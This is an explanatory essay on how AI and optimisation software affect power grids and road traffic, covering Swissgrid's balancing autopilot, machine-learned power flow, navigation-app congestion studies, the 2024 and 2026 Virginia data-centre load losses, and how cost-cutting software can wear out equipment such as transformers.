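A better test came in January 2026, when Swissgrid changed the price of imbalances. Balance groups now earn money when they depart from their schedules in a direction that helps the grid. The imbalance exceeded 500 MW in 531 quarter-hours in 2025 but in only 13 between January and 7 June 2026, according to figures that the regulator, ElCom, presented in Egli's *Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026* (2026), the slides of another Swissgrid meeting.

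The remaining imbalances are harder to forecast. Moehring reports that they switch between surplus and shortage 20% more often. Their autocorrelation, a measure of how well one imbalance predicts later ones, fell from 0.85 to 0.72. The original model needed two years of historical data, all of it from the old pricing system. Swissgrid had warned in November 2025 that a balance group might correct its own position after the autopilot had already ordered energy to fix the same imbalance, which would make the grid overshoot.

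Swissgrid responded by adding a model that adapts quickly to recent data and by automatically selecting the most accurate model. It also made the optimiser account for the risk of needing large corrections. This resembles the change Newman and colleagues made to their forest model, since both objectives penalise plans that go badly wrong.

The autopilot also depends on data from balance groups. Marco Lenzin, a scheduling specialist at Swissgrid, explains in Egli's slides that these groups often reported internal trades late or not at all, which gave the software a distorted picture of their positions. From 23 June 2026, power exchange records take priority when they conflict with the groups' reports. Moehring says that balance groups' open positions create unpredictable imbalances of more than 150 MW every week, and gives an example of a destabilising position at a time when the full secondary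 reserve was in use. Swissgrid wants better position data partly to keep this reserve available for real emergencies.

### Machine-learned solutions to optimal power flow

Grid operators also have to decide how much each power station should generate. *Optimal power flow* is the cheapest dispatch that respects the network's limits. In simplified form, the problem is to

minimise the total of C(P) over all power stations,

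where P is a station's output and C(P) is its cost, subject to four conditions:

- power entering each point of the network equals power leaving it
- each power station stays within its operating range
- each voltage stays within its allowed range
- each line carries no more than its rating.

To enforce the N-1 rule in full, the operator adds another set of conditions for each possible failure, so a network with 10,000 components could have 10,000 extra sets.

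The equations for alternating current (AC) are nonlinear and slow to solve on a large network. Operators often use a linear approximation called DC optimal power flow, which is much faster but ignores differences in voltage. They can keep flows a little below the limits to allow for its errors and for changes between calculations. A faster solver could let operators reduce this margin by replacing an old or approximate calculation with a detailed one based on the grid's latest conditions.

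A neural network trained on many solved examples can compute a dispatch directly from grid demand. Dada (2026), a doctoral student at Cambridge, warns that purely data-driven models often violate the physical equations and operating limits, which makes them too risky for grid operators.

This weakness arises because the cheapest plan usually sits at one or more limits, as the water tank showed. If the best dispatch loads a line to exactly 1,000 MW, and a neural network's answer is randomly 1% too high or too low, half its plans will overload the line, so a plan can be unusable even when the average error is tiny.

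The size of the network matters when judging a claimed violation rate. On a network with 20,000 limits, a solver that meets 99.9% of them still breaks 20. The rate also doesn't show how severe the worst violation is. A useful test would report the network's size, the share of plans with any violation, the largest violation, and what happens when a line is already out of service. Dada gives no violation rates.

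Engineers can combine machine learning with a conventional solver. The neural network might supply a first guess, or predict which limits will matter so that the solver has less to calculate. Dada notes that this loses some of the speed, and that some violations can persist. Engineers could also give the neural network limits that are 2% lower than the real ones. This should reduce violations, but it also puts back some of the margin that the faster software was supposed to remove.

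Machine learning's advantage over simpler methods isn't always large. Dada and Neil Lawrence found that a plain linear model fitted to data could outperform DC optimal power flow and sometimes matched or beat machine-learning solutions. Their own machine-learning model outperformed the linear model on only some data sets. They have since combined machine learning with a new solver for the power-flow equations, and were still testing it on larger grids in September 2026.

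Using such models for planning is safer than using them for live dispatch, because engineers have time to check the answers. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* describes GridSearch, a Brookhaven National Laboratory system that screens thousands of places where a data centre might connect to the grid. Its developers claim it is up to 1,000 times faster than conventional simulation. If engineers run a conventional study before construction, it should catch a site that the model wrongly approved.

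Operators may not need machine learning to get this speed. T&D World's *envelio Aims to Accelerate Simulation, Reduce Grid Interconnection Backlog through 'Physics-First' Software* describes a solver that runs on graphics processors and calculates the physics directly. Its maker, envelio, claims that it is up to 20,000 times faster than standard desktop tools. If that is even close to true, operators have less reason to accept a neural network's errors in exchange for speed.

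### Could software free 300 GW on the US grid?

In July 2026, several outlets reported that software could free about 300 gigawatts (GW) of capacity on the US grid without new power plants. Engineers Ireland's *Uncovering 300GW on USA's power grid* attributes the figure to Amit Narayan, founder and chief executive of GridCARE, who gave it on a podcast and expected the gain within three to five years. TechRadar's *AI-powered software could recover 300GW of hidden capacity* attributes it to the company's own simulations. No study supporting the figure appears to have been published, so outsiders can't check what GridCARE assumed about equipment failures.

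The clearest clue comes from pv magazine (2026), which reports that US utilities plan for the loss of any two major components at once, known as the N-2 rule. A system with 10,000 components would have 100 million combinations to check, or about 50 million if each pair is counted once. Utilities couldn't calculate them all, so they built for the worst case. On this account, better software would let them keep the rule but replace guesswork with calculation. Any capacity that passed every test would be a real saving.

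The article also blames this caution for the US grid running at only about a third of its capacity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because utilities build a grid for the few hours of highest demand. Much of it would be idle on a mild spring night even if nothing ever failed. A data centre that runs all day and night can't make much use of capacity that isn't available on hot afternoons. It might be able to connect if it agreed to cut its demand at those times, but if it then didn't, other customers would be more likely to lose power.

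The 300 GW figure looks very high compared with estimates from RAND, an American research institute. *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that using spare transmission capacity, through technologies such as dynamic line ratings, could add between zero and a little over 7 GW by 2030.

The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. GridCARE's 300 GW may include some of the 65–130 GW that RAND counts separately for improving the process of connecting to the grid. Even so, the highest estimates from all four of RAND's categories, which include faster permits and greater use of backup generators, add up to only 297 GW. RAND's *How Much More Power Can the U.S. Grid Provide for AI?* (2026) projects that the country will add about 82 GW of available capacity by 2030, net of power station closures. For now, the 300 GW figure is best treated as GridCARE's claim about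 its own product.

### RAND's simulated cold week

AI can also move a grid further from its limits by reducing demand. Researchers at RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe, when heating strained the grid. In the simulation, AI adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to keep them at the right temperature with less energy. This more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.

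Using AI to move some electricity use to cheaper hours barely affected prices, but it increased reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines by AI produced almost no savings.

Here the extra margin comes from using less electricity while the same power stations remain available. The benefit to reliability would last only if the operator kept that margin. If it responded to the larger reserves by closing a power station, or by connecting a new factory, the grid could end up as close to its limits as before. (Hirschhorn's law of stretched systems predicts something like this.)

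Saving energy can also burden the people in the buildings. RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy away from older, inefficient homes if that improved the grid's performance. Part of the saving would then come from people living in colder homes. RAND also warns that AI might make erratic decisions during natural disasters and other emergencies that are poorly represented in its training data. An extreme cold spell could be one such emergency, and the simulation covers only a single week.

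### Can preventing small blackouts cause larger ones?

The OPA model, which Dobson, Carreras and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, simulates a power grid over many years. It contains a simple optimiser but no AI.

On each simulated day, demand varies randomly and the program finds the cheapest dispatch using linear equations. Some lines fail by chance. Any line running at its limit may also fail, with a set probability. The program then finds a new dispatch for the remaining network, which may push other lines to their limits, where they may fail too. This continues until no more lines fail. If the grid can't meet all the demand, the model counts the shortfall as a blackout.

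Two slower processes change the simulated grid over the years. Demand grows, which brings lines closer to their limits, and after a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that were overloaded. Under these opposing processes, the grid settles close to a critical point where blackouts of many sizes occur, and large ones are much more common than a normal distribution would predict.

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues then tested ways to reduce blackouts. In one test, no line could fail from overload until a minimum number of lines were overloaded. This represents operators who can handle a few overloads but not many at once. The change made small blackouts less common but large ones more common.

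Small and large blackouts are connected in the model because each blackout leads to upgrades. If operators prevent the small ones, engineers strengthen fewer lines while demand continues to grow. When a failure occurs that operators can't contain, more of the grid is close to its limits, so the failure spreads further.

AI that quickly relieves minor overloads could have the same effect. So could a weather-based line rating, if a utility relied on it to cancel a rebuild and demand then grew to use up the extra capacity. In both cases, customers would have fewer minor power cuts for years, and reliability statistics would improve while the risk of a major blackout increased.

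This outcome isn't inevitable. Planning rules make real utilities look ahead, so they don't wait for a blackout before they upgrade a line. They could also use the same software to find which lines are overloaded most often and need strengthening first. The OPA model's linear equations leave out voltage problems, and its result depends on how it links blackouts to investment. That result gives regulators a good reason to check that upgrades continue when small blackouts become rare, but it doesn't show that AI has already made any real grid more fragile.

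### What caused the Iberian blackout?

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power completely. Digital Substation reports losses of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The cascading failure took about 90 seconds, and restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published an expert panel's final report on the 2025 Iberian blackout. The 49-member panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output, and generators disconnecting in Spain. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel called the Iberian system's inability to control high voltage a key factor. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said that renewable energy was not the problem, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and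 oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes that day's blackout as the first in the Continental European grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections together with rising voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. If a generator was helping to hold the voltage down, disconnecting it makes the voltage rise further, which may cause more generators to disconnect.

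ENTSO-E's summary of the causes doesn't include AI, but the blackout shows the danger of optimising with an incomplete model of the grid. DC optimal power flow leaves out voltage, so a dispatch could meet all its constraints and still leave the grid vulnerable to this kind of cascade. The N-1 rule wouldn't necessarily prevent it either, because it covers the loss of one component, not a long series of disconnections.

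No inquiry into a major blackout appears to have named an AI optimiser as a cause, but ordinary software contributed to the August 2003 blackout in the US and Canada. The two governments' investigation found that an alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed without the operators realising. They didn't know how serious the situation was until it was too late to contain it.

The absence of AI from these findings is only weak evidence that it is safe. Automatic systems like Swissgrid's are new, and major blackouts are rare. An inquiry might also miss the role of an optimiser that had reduced margins over several years, because the immediate cause would still be a failed line or a disconnected generator.

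## What happens when many operators optimise the same network?

When several optimisers share a network, decisions that are good individually can produce a bad combined result. The overshoot Swissgrid warned about, in which a balance group and the autopilot both correct the same imbalance, would be a small example.

Most of the evidence comes from roads, because millions of drivers already follow route-planning software. The evidence for electricity grids consists of one exploratory simulation and some real incidents in which older automatic equipment in many places reacted the same way at once.

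### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel from a suburb to a city by either of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so drivers who care only about their own journeys all take it. Then x is 1 and everyone travels for an hour. A planner who could assign drivers to roads would minimise the average time,

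x × x + (1 − x) × 1.

Its slope, 2x − 1, is zero when x is one half, which gives an average of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 hours.

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost when everyone chooses selfishly divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1/0.75, or 4/3. (If selfish choices can settle into more than one pattern, the definition uses the worst.)

The planner's split makes nobody worse off than before, since half the drivers still take an hour and the others take half an hour. But it won't last without enforcement, because anyone on the wide road could save nearly half an hour by switching. Drivers who switch slow down everyone already on the narrow road without compensating them, so the delay is an externality. A toll on the narrow road that drivers valued at half an hour would remove the incentive to switch.

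On networks where travel times rise linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy can't exceed 4/3. Real roads slow down more abruptly as they fill. If the narrow road took x⁴ hours, selfish drivers would still spend an hour on it, but the best split of traffic would average about 28 minutes, for a price of anarchy of 2.15.

### Do navigation apps make traffic worse?

Before mobile apps, most drivers stuck to freeways and main roads, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018). Not knowing the alternatives kept most of them out of Pigou's selfish outcome. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (2017) models what happens as drivers learn about other routes. Traffic moves from the freeway onto arterial roads until both take equally long, at about 17% app use. No driver can then gain by switching, as in Pigou's example, but total travel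 time isn't necessarily as low as possible. Arterial roads also handle through traffic less efficiently because they have traffic lights and stop signs. In a later model, *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), live route advice can increase total travel time and leave traffic stuck at the entrance to the network.

App users themselves seem to gain. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Google's simulation study of Salt Lake City, found that the app cut their travel time by 6.5% and their carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions by 1.7% on average. For users it sent on a different route, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier, and Google expected larger savings as congestion returned.

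In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues tested whether such savings last as more drivers use apps. They collected routes from six services run by four companies, then simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with between 0% and 100% of drivers following them. On quiet roads, the apps usually cut emissions. In heavy traffic, the result depended on the city and on how many drivers used the apps. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services cut CO₂ by 19–22% when every driver followed them. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 20–70% of drivers used an app, depending on the service, and even then the average saving was only 3.3%. At higher levels of use, four of the six services raised Rome's emissions by 0.5–9.1% compared with no app use.

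A TomTom service that looks for fuel-saving routes followed much the same pattern. A route that saves fuel for one driver may no longer do so when thousands take it.

The apps also moved pollution onto highways and major arterial roads, which made up about 6% of the road network. As app use went from zero to 100%, these roads' share of emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan. People living beside them would get more fumes and noise, even though the apps reduced Milan's total emissions.

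This seems to contradict the usual complaint that apps send traffic down side streets. The difference may come from how Cornacchia and colleagues simulated drivers without an app. For each driver, the program multiplied the expected time on every stretch of road by a random number between 1 and 5, then picked the fastest route. These simulated drivers probably use side streets more than real ones do, so the apps would appear to move traffic back to the main roads. The results were similar with maximum factors of 3 and 7, but those drivers probably use side streets too much as well.

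The simulated apps also used typical traffic conditions, so they couldn't steer anyone around a jam as it formed. This might make apps look worse than they are, but Cornacchia and colleagues think they probably underestimated the harm, because real apps and drivers keep reacting to each other.

### Google's experiment on real roads

In 2018, the Berkeley researcher Alexandre Bayen told Route Fifty that the effect of apps on whole traffic systems was "an open problem". *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a field experiment in ten large US cities on which he later collaborated with Google. Google picked about 100 congested stretches of road in each city. On some days, Google Maps treated those stretches as slower than they were, so it favoured alternatives that took about as long and used similar types of road. Over six months, Google compared those days with days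 when Maps worked as usual.

The change affected under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by around 2% on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35% across all roads that gained or lost traffic (0.5% at the busiest times). Fuel consumption on the chosen stretches fell by 0.5–1%. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which gained a little traffic.

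This is stronger evidence than any of the simulations, although Google was testing its own product. It shows that ordinary app routing leaves some avoidable congestion. But Google compared two versions of its app, so the test doesn't show whether traffic would be better or worse with no apps.

More coordination could save more travel time. Physics Today's *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016) reports a study of five cities, including Boston and Lisbon, in which drivers reduced total travel time if some accepted routes a few minutes longer. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes what is probably the same study and puts the reduction in time lost to congestion at up to 30%. Because that percentage applies only to the delay, a driver who loses six minutes to congestion on a half-hour commute would save about two minutes at most.

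### Side streets and crashes

An average for a whole city can hide a large change on one street. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a freeway carries 6,000 cars an hour and an app sends 2% of them through a street that used to carry 60. This triples traffic on the street but hardly changes it on the freeway. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) argues that such traffic also wears out roads not designed for it, leaving local authorities and residents to pay for the repairs. The argument is sensible, but the paper offers no measurements.

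Most of the evidence on residential streets consists of complaints and countermeasures. The New Jersey town of Leonia closed many streets to through traffic at rush hour and fined drivers from elsewhere, according to Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019). Residents of other places reported fake accidents in navigation apps to keep drivers away. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes similar trouble in France. These reports show that some streets got busier, or at least that residents thought so, but they don't show how common the problem is.

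Evidence on crashes is weaker still. Segarra (2018) reported in *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* that residents of a very steep street in Los Angeles blamed apps for a string of accidents. We can't tell whether they were right without crash counts from before and after the apps came into use, both there and on similar streets nearby. Software can also route people for safety, and Cornacchia and colleagues cite research in which some routing strategies reduced the risk of accidents.

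### RAND's simulated grid

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from RAND, simulated what happens as AI spreads among the companies on one electricity grid. They adapted a game that other researchers had published in 2020. Its players are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply many customers and decide how much demand to take on. Their payoffs are

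generator: −(cost of production) − λ × |mismatch|

aggregator: (benefit from consumption) − λ × |mismatch|.

Social welfare in the model is the aggregators' total benefits minus the generators' total costs, minus λ × |mismatch|. The mismatch is the difference between total demand, including losses in the wires, and total generation. λ is a large number, so any imbalance carries a large penalty for everyone.

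Under these formulas, an operator that raises its own payoff raises social welfare by the same amount, so unlike drivers on Pigou's narrow road, it doesn't gain at other people's expense. If the simulated grid does badly, the cause must be mistakes or poor coordination.

Each step of the game works as follows:

1. The program cuts some randomly chosen operators off from the communication network.
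2. It picks one operator at random to reconsider its plan. If that operator is offline, it keeps its old plan.
3. If the operator is online, it draws an action at random, with a probability proportional to exp(T × payoff). Better actions are more likely, and a higher T makes mistakes rarer.
4. All the other operators keep their plans, and the next step begins.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI as four separate advantages that some operators had. They tested each advantage at several adoption levels, mostly with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 adopters of each type, and also with adopters only among the generators or only among the aggregators. They ran every case 50 times for 1,000 steps.

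| Advantage from AI | How the model represents it | Result as more operators adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | Can take any feasible action, while others can take only actions close to their current one | More runs drifted to a much worse equilibrium |
| Speed | Gets more turns to change its plan | Stable |
| Reliability | Half as likely to go offline | Stable |
| Better selection | Higher T, so fewer mistakes | Stable |

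With a wider choice of actions and one adopter of each type, social welfare rose slowly towards its highest level, near zero on the model's scale. With three or six of each type (the paper's text and figure labels differ on which), it reached that level faster and mostly stayed there. With 10 or 12, it rose faster still, but more of the runs then fell towards an equilibrium at around −4.5 million.

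This is because an operator limited to small changes can make only small mistakes, which the next operator can correct. An operator with a full range of actions will occasionally make a huge mistake. The next operator may be unable to compensate, either because it can make only small changes or because its role limits what it can do, as when a generator can only partly offset an aggregator's error. It may also make a mistake of its own.

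Tapia and colleagues then restricted the *action space*, the set of actions an automated system may take. When AI-enabled operators could choose only actions near their current ones but kept their other advantages, the grid settled at about −970,000. That is much better than −4.5 million but well below the averages of about −15,000 and −16,000 in the best runs with few adopters. They suggest that a looser limit might have done better, but they didn't test one.

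These results call for a lot of caution. Tapia and colleagues could not fully replicate the 2020 model they built on. The original had one stable outcome, but their version also had the higher level near zero, and runs drifted down from it to −4.5 million before the researchers added any AI. Every operator in that base model can take any action, an ability the paper later reserves for operators with AI. So the experiment mainly shows that the grid was steadier when many operators could make only small changes. People with the same freedom as the AI would presumably have caused the same drift.

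A real optimiser would also be less likely than the simulated ones to pick a terrible action by chance. The main runs tested one advantage at a time, so they don't show what happens when an operator has both a wider choice and better judgement. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. RAND released the paper without peer review. Tapia and colleagues call it exploratory and say other algorithms may behave differently.

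In its account for general readers, RAND says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of AI-using operators' unexpected moves. The model does not represent such confusion, so this claim is better read as an interpretation of the result.

### When the backup uses the same software

The simulated operators make their mistakes independently, but real operators that buy the same product might make them at the same time, which would undermine redundancy.

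Suppose a control room has a main forecast and a backup, and each is badly wrong in 1% of hours. If their errors are independent, both fail together in 0.01% of hours, or about one hour a year. If the backup runs on the same model, both fail in 1% of hours, or 88 hours a year, and the backup is useless against this kind of error. If a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each forecast's failures and the rest are independent, they fail together for about nine hours a year.

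Neighbouring grids face the same problem when they share reserves. In the earlier example, an operator whose forecast error had a standard deviation of 100 MW bought 233 MW of reserve. Four such operators would need 932 MW if each kept its own. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, so the combined standard deviation is 200 MW and 466 MW is enough for the same 1% chance of a shortage. But if all four switch to one vendor's model and their errors become identical, the combined standard deviation is 400 MW, and the shared 466 MW falls short in about 12% of hours. An operator checking its own forecast could miss this change, because the forecast would be exactly as accurate as before.

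Prices can synchronise customers even when all the software works correctly. The town's pumping program starts when the cheap night rate begins, and so might every car charger in the region. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each start when the rate drops, demand jumps by 700 MW almost at once. Moving demand to cheaper hours prevented sharp swings in RAND's simulated cold week, but it could create them if everyone moved to the same minute.

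Buying from different vendors may help less than it seems. Routes from the different navigation services that Cornacchia and colleagues compared overlapped by 76% on average, and simulations with a mixture of services gave much the same results as those with one. Competing products can behave alike because they pursue similar goals with similar methods. (This shows that their recommendations coincide, which isn't quite the same as failing together.)

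Sharing can still be safer if the shared product is good enough. Two independent forecasts that each fail in 5% of hours fail together in 0.25% of hours, so one shared model that fails in 0.1% of hours would cause fewer simultaneous failures. A vendor can also fix a fault for all its customers at once, though it could send them all a faulty update the same way.

### How data centres left the grid together

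In Virginia, many machines have already reacted to one event in the same way. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried to reconnect it three times in case the fault had cleared. It hadn't, so the grid had six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds but cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

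NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, reviewed an event in which about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* doesn't name the state, but the grid operator PJM places the event in the zone of Dominion, a Virginia utility.

The data centres' protection settings, not AI, caused the disconnection. Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over when the grid's voltage drops, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some also count the drops, an approach NERC's staff have called "3 strikes you're out". A typical setting moves the data centre to backup power after three drops within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand.

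 The phrase comes from NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025), a set of slides about the event.

When the third voltage drop came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The settings for reconnecting the line and for counting voltage drops each made sense to their owners, but together they let one broken device disconnect a large city's worth of demand.

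A sudden loss of demand is dangerous because it leaves power stations producing too much, which raises frequency and voltage. This time the effects were mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, compared with the normal 60, and recovered in about four minutes, and operators switched off equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC notes that planners have historically prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not of this much demand. The N-1 rule also leaves a gap if planners test the loss of a line without checking how many customers' machines will react to it.

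A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Data centres with a combined demand of 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, and PJM reports that another 1,099 MW disconnected in response. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these two figures. As in the Iberian blackout, rising voltage and disconnections reinforced each other. PJM brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

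Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, attributes the event to the data centres' likely failure to stay connected during a brief fault, an ability called ride-through. PJM had already seen wind and solar equipment disconnect during minor faults, also because of its settings, and approved voluntary guidelines for it in 2019. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and similar customers. The first set is due by the end of 2026 but won't cover ride-through. PJM expects standards for that in 2027.

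## Does AI lead operators to defer maintenance and wear out equipment?

AI can lead an operator to service equipment earlier or later, and to run it gently or hard, depending on what the software is set to optimise. Damage from neglected maintenance builds up over years, whereas the data centres in Virginia left the grid within seconds. By the time a machine fails, the managers who saved money by deferring its maintenance may have changed jobs, and the company may have sold it. Good evidence shows that hard use wears out equipment and that deferred maintenance can kill people, but most of it comes from cases without AI. There is much less evidence that AI has prevented or caused failures.

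### From a sensor to a work order

*Predictive maintenance* means servicing a machine when data suggest that it is likely to fail, instead of at fixed intervals or after it breaks. A typical system works like this:

1. Sensors record something that changes as the machine wears, such as the vibration of a bearing or the gases dissolved in a transformer's oil.
2. A model trained on the records of similar machines turns the readings into a chance of failure within a set period, or an estimate of remaining life.
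3. The software compares that estimate with a threshold that somebody has chosen.
4. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the software issues a work order or adds the machine to a planner's list.

Some systems use old records instead of live sensors. In *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, Rudin, Waltz and colleagues describe a way to use a power company's historical data to estimate which components are most likely to fail, so that the company can decide what to repair first.

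Past maintenance can distort a model's predictions of equipment failure. Suppose a utility's most heavily loaded pumps rarely fail because it has always serviced them twice as often as the others. A model trained on those records might predict that heavily loaded pumps are unlikely to fail. A planner who relied on it would cut the servicing that had kept them running. Engineers can correct for this if they know who serviced what and when, but old maintenance records are often patchy.

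### Cutting a budget by moving the threshold

A maintenance job that costs M and reliably prevents a failure costing F is worth doing when the chance of that failure without the job is greater than M/F. The same rule applies to buying a megawatt of reserve.

In this invented example, an operator has 1,000 machines. Servicing one costs $5,000. A failure costs the operator $100,000 and other people $400,000. Servicing a machine is therefore worthwhile for the operator if its chance of failing is above 5%, and for society if it is above 1%. The model sorts the machines into four groups by their chance of failing this year: 20 machines at 20%, 80 at 6%, 200 at 1.5% and 700 at 0.2%.

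| Threshold | Jobs a year | Jobs on machines that wouldn't have failed | Failures a year | Operator's total cost | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 288 | 1.4 | $1.64 million | $0.56 million |
| 5% | 100 | 91 | 4.4 | $0.94 million | $1.76 million |
| 10% | 20 | 16 | 9.2 | $1.02 million | $3.68 million |

At every threshold, most of the maintenance work turns out to be unnecessary, because nobody knows in advance which machines will fail. Raising the threshold avoids some of that work, but more machines fail.

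Suppose head office tells the maintenance manager to cut spending by 80%. The manager can do this by raising the threshold from 5% to 10%, without cancelling any job individually. The share of jobs that prevent a failure rises from 9% to 20%, so the programme looks better targeted. The company loses $80,000 a year overall, but the maintenance department saves $400,000, and the cost of the extra failures may fall on another department's budget.

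When maintenance follows a fixed schedule, a skipped service goes on a list of overdue jobs, and a regulator can ask how long the list is. If software orders maintenance only when a machine's predicted chance of failure reaches a threshold, the operator can skip the same services by raising the threshold, which makes the list shorter. The 80 machines with a 6% chance of failure don't count as overdue, because the software no longer issues work orders for them.

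### The multitask argument

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains in general terms why companies neglect their equipment when they reward something else. In one example, a factory pays workers for each item they make. The workers produce more, but they may also misuse or neglect the machines.

In a simplified version of their model, a worker divides attention between output, t₁, and care of the machine, t₂. The employer can't observe attention directly, so pay depends on a measure of each task:

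pay = fixed wage + α₁ × (measured output) + α₂ × (measured condition of the machine).

The burden of effort on the worker, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an hour of either task is equally tiring and the worker has reason to spend it on whichever pays more. If nobody can measure the machine's condition, α₂, the reward for maintaining it, is zero in practice, and the worker pays less attention to the machine as α₁, the reward for output, rises. The employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even though output is easy to measure. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it.

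The argument also applies to infrastructure if we substitute cost savings for output. Savings show up every month, but the condition of a buried cable may not become clear for decades. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that most accounting systems reduce an asset's value on a fixed schedule based on its original price. A machine's recorded value is therefore the same whether the company maintains it or ruins it.

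An optimiser makes the imbalance between cutting costs and looking after equipment more extreme. A manager with a bonus for cutting costs might still look after the equipment out of habit or professional pride. Software that minimises operating cost gives no weight to the equipment's condition unless someone adds it to the objective or the constraints. The comparison with a manager isn't exact, because software doesn't get tired; the trade-off is instead between money, crew hours and the equipment's remaining life.

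Predictive maintenance could also ease the problem, because it makes the condition of equipment easier to measure. If a company can measure wear and subtract its cost from a manager's savings, it can safely offer a larger bonus for saving money. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can give the care of a machine to someone other than its user, or restrict what the user may do with it. A third option is for the worker to own the machine, which gives them a reason to look after it, though they may then be too careful with it.

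### How heat uses up a transformer

Paper insulates the windings inside many transformers. Heat makes the paper brittle, so it is more likely to fail during a short circuit. The paper ages fastest at the hottest point of the winding, known as the hot spot.

For ordinary insulating paper, the usual formula for the rate of ageing is

V = 2^((T − 98)/6),

where T is the hot-spot temperature in °C. The rate is 1 at 98°C, which counts as normal, and doubles with every 6°C. The formula matches the values in the International Electrotechnical Commission's loading guide, IEC (2005), which gives a rate of 0.5 at 92°C and 4 at 110°C.

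Suppose a transformer has been running at a steady 92°C, so it ages at half the normal rate. An optimiser then sends more power through it at the evening peak, which raises the hot spot to 110°C for four hours a day. The average rate becomes

(4 × 4 + 20 × 0.5) / 24 = 26/24 ≈ 1.08.

The transformer now ages more than twice as fast as before, and the four hot hours account for over 60% of the ageing. The average temperature has risen only from 92°C to 95°C. An engineer who put the 95°C average into the formula would get an ageing rate of 0.71, which is about a third too low.

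A temperature limit doesn't prevent this. IEC sets a limit of 120°C for normal daily loading, and at that temperature the formula gives ageing at nearly 13 times the normal rate. An optimiser could run equipment at 120°C all year, staying within the limit, and use up more than 12 years of normal insulation life. The limit mainly protects against sudden damage, such as the gas bubbles that can form above 140°C and weaken the insulation.

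Suppose the transformer cost $3 million and its insulation would last 20 years at the normal rate of ageing (these numbers are also invented). At a steady 92°C it lasts 40 years, so it costs $75,000 a year. With the hot evenings it lasts about 18.5 years and costs $162,500 a year. If the extra evening power earns the operator $50,000 a year, the operator loses $37,500 a year overall by running the transformer hot. But if the accountants spread the price over 40 years, they charge $75,000 a year in both cases and record a gain of $50,000 a year from the hot evenings. The transformer's book value is still about $1.6 million when it wears out.

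A company that owns the transformer for its whole life, and can't pass on the cost of the wear, has underestimated its own costs. If a company sells the transformer after ten years, the buyer pays, unless the buyer tests the insulation and bargains down the price. If a regulator lets the company charge customers for a replacement, future customers pay. A regulated company may even profit from early replacement, because regulators often allow a return on investment in new equipment.

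Using up the insulation faster can also be a real saving. At a steady 80°C, the same transformer's insulation would last 160 years by the formula, long after other parts had failed or the town had outgrown the transformer. Running it hotter would use up insulation life that would otherwise be wasted.

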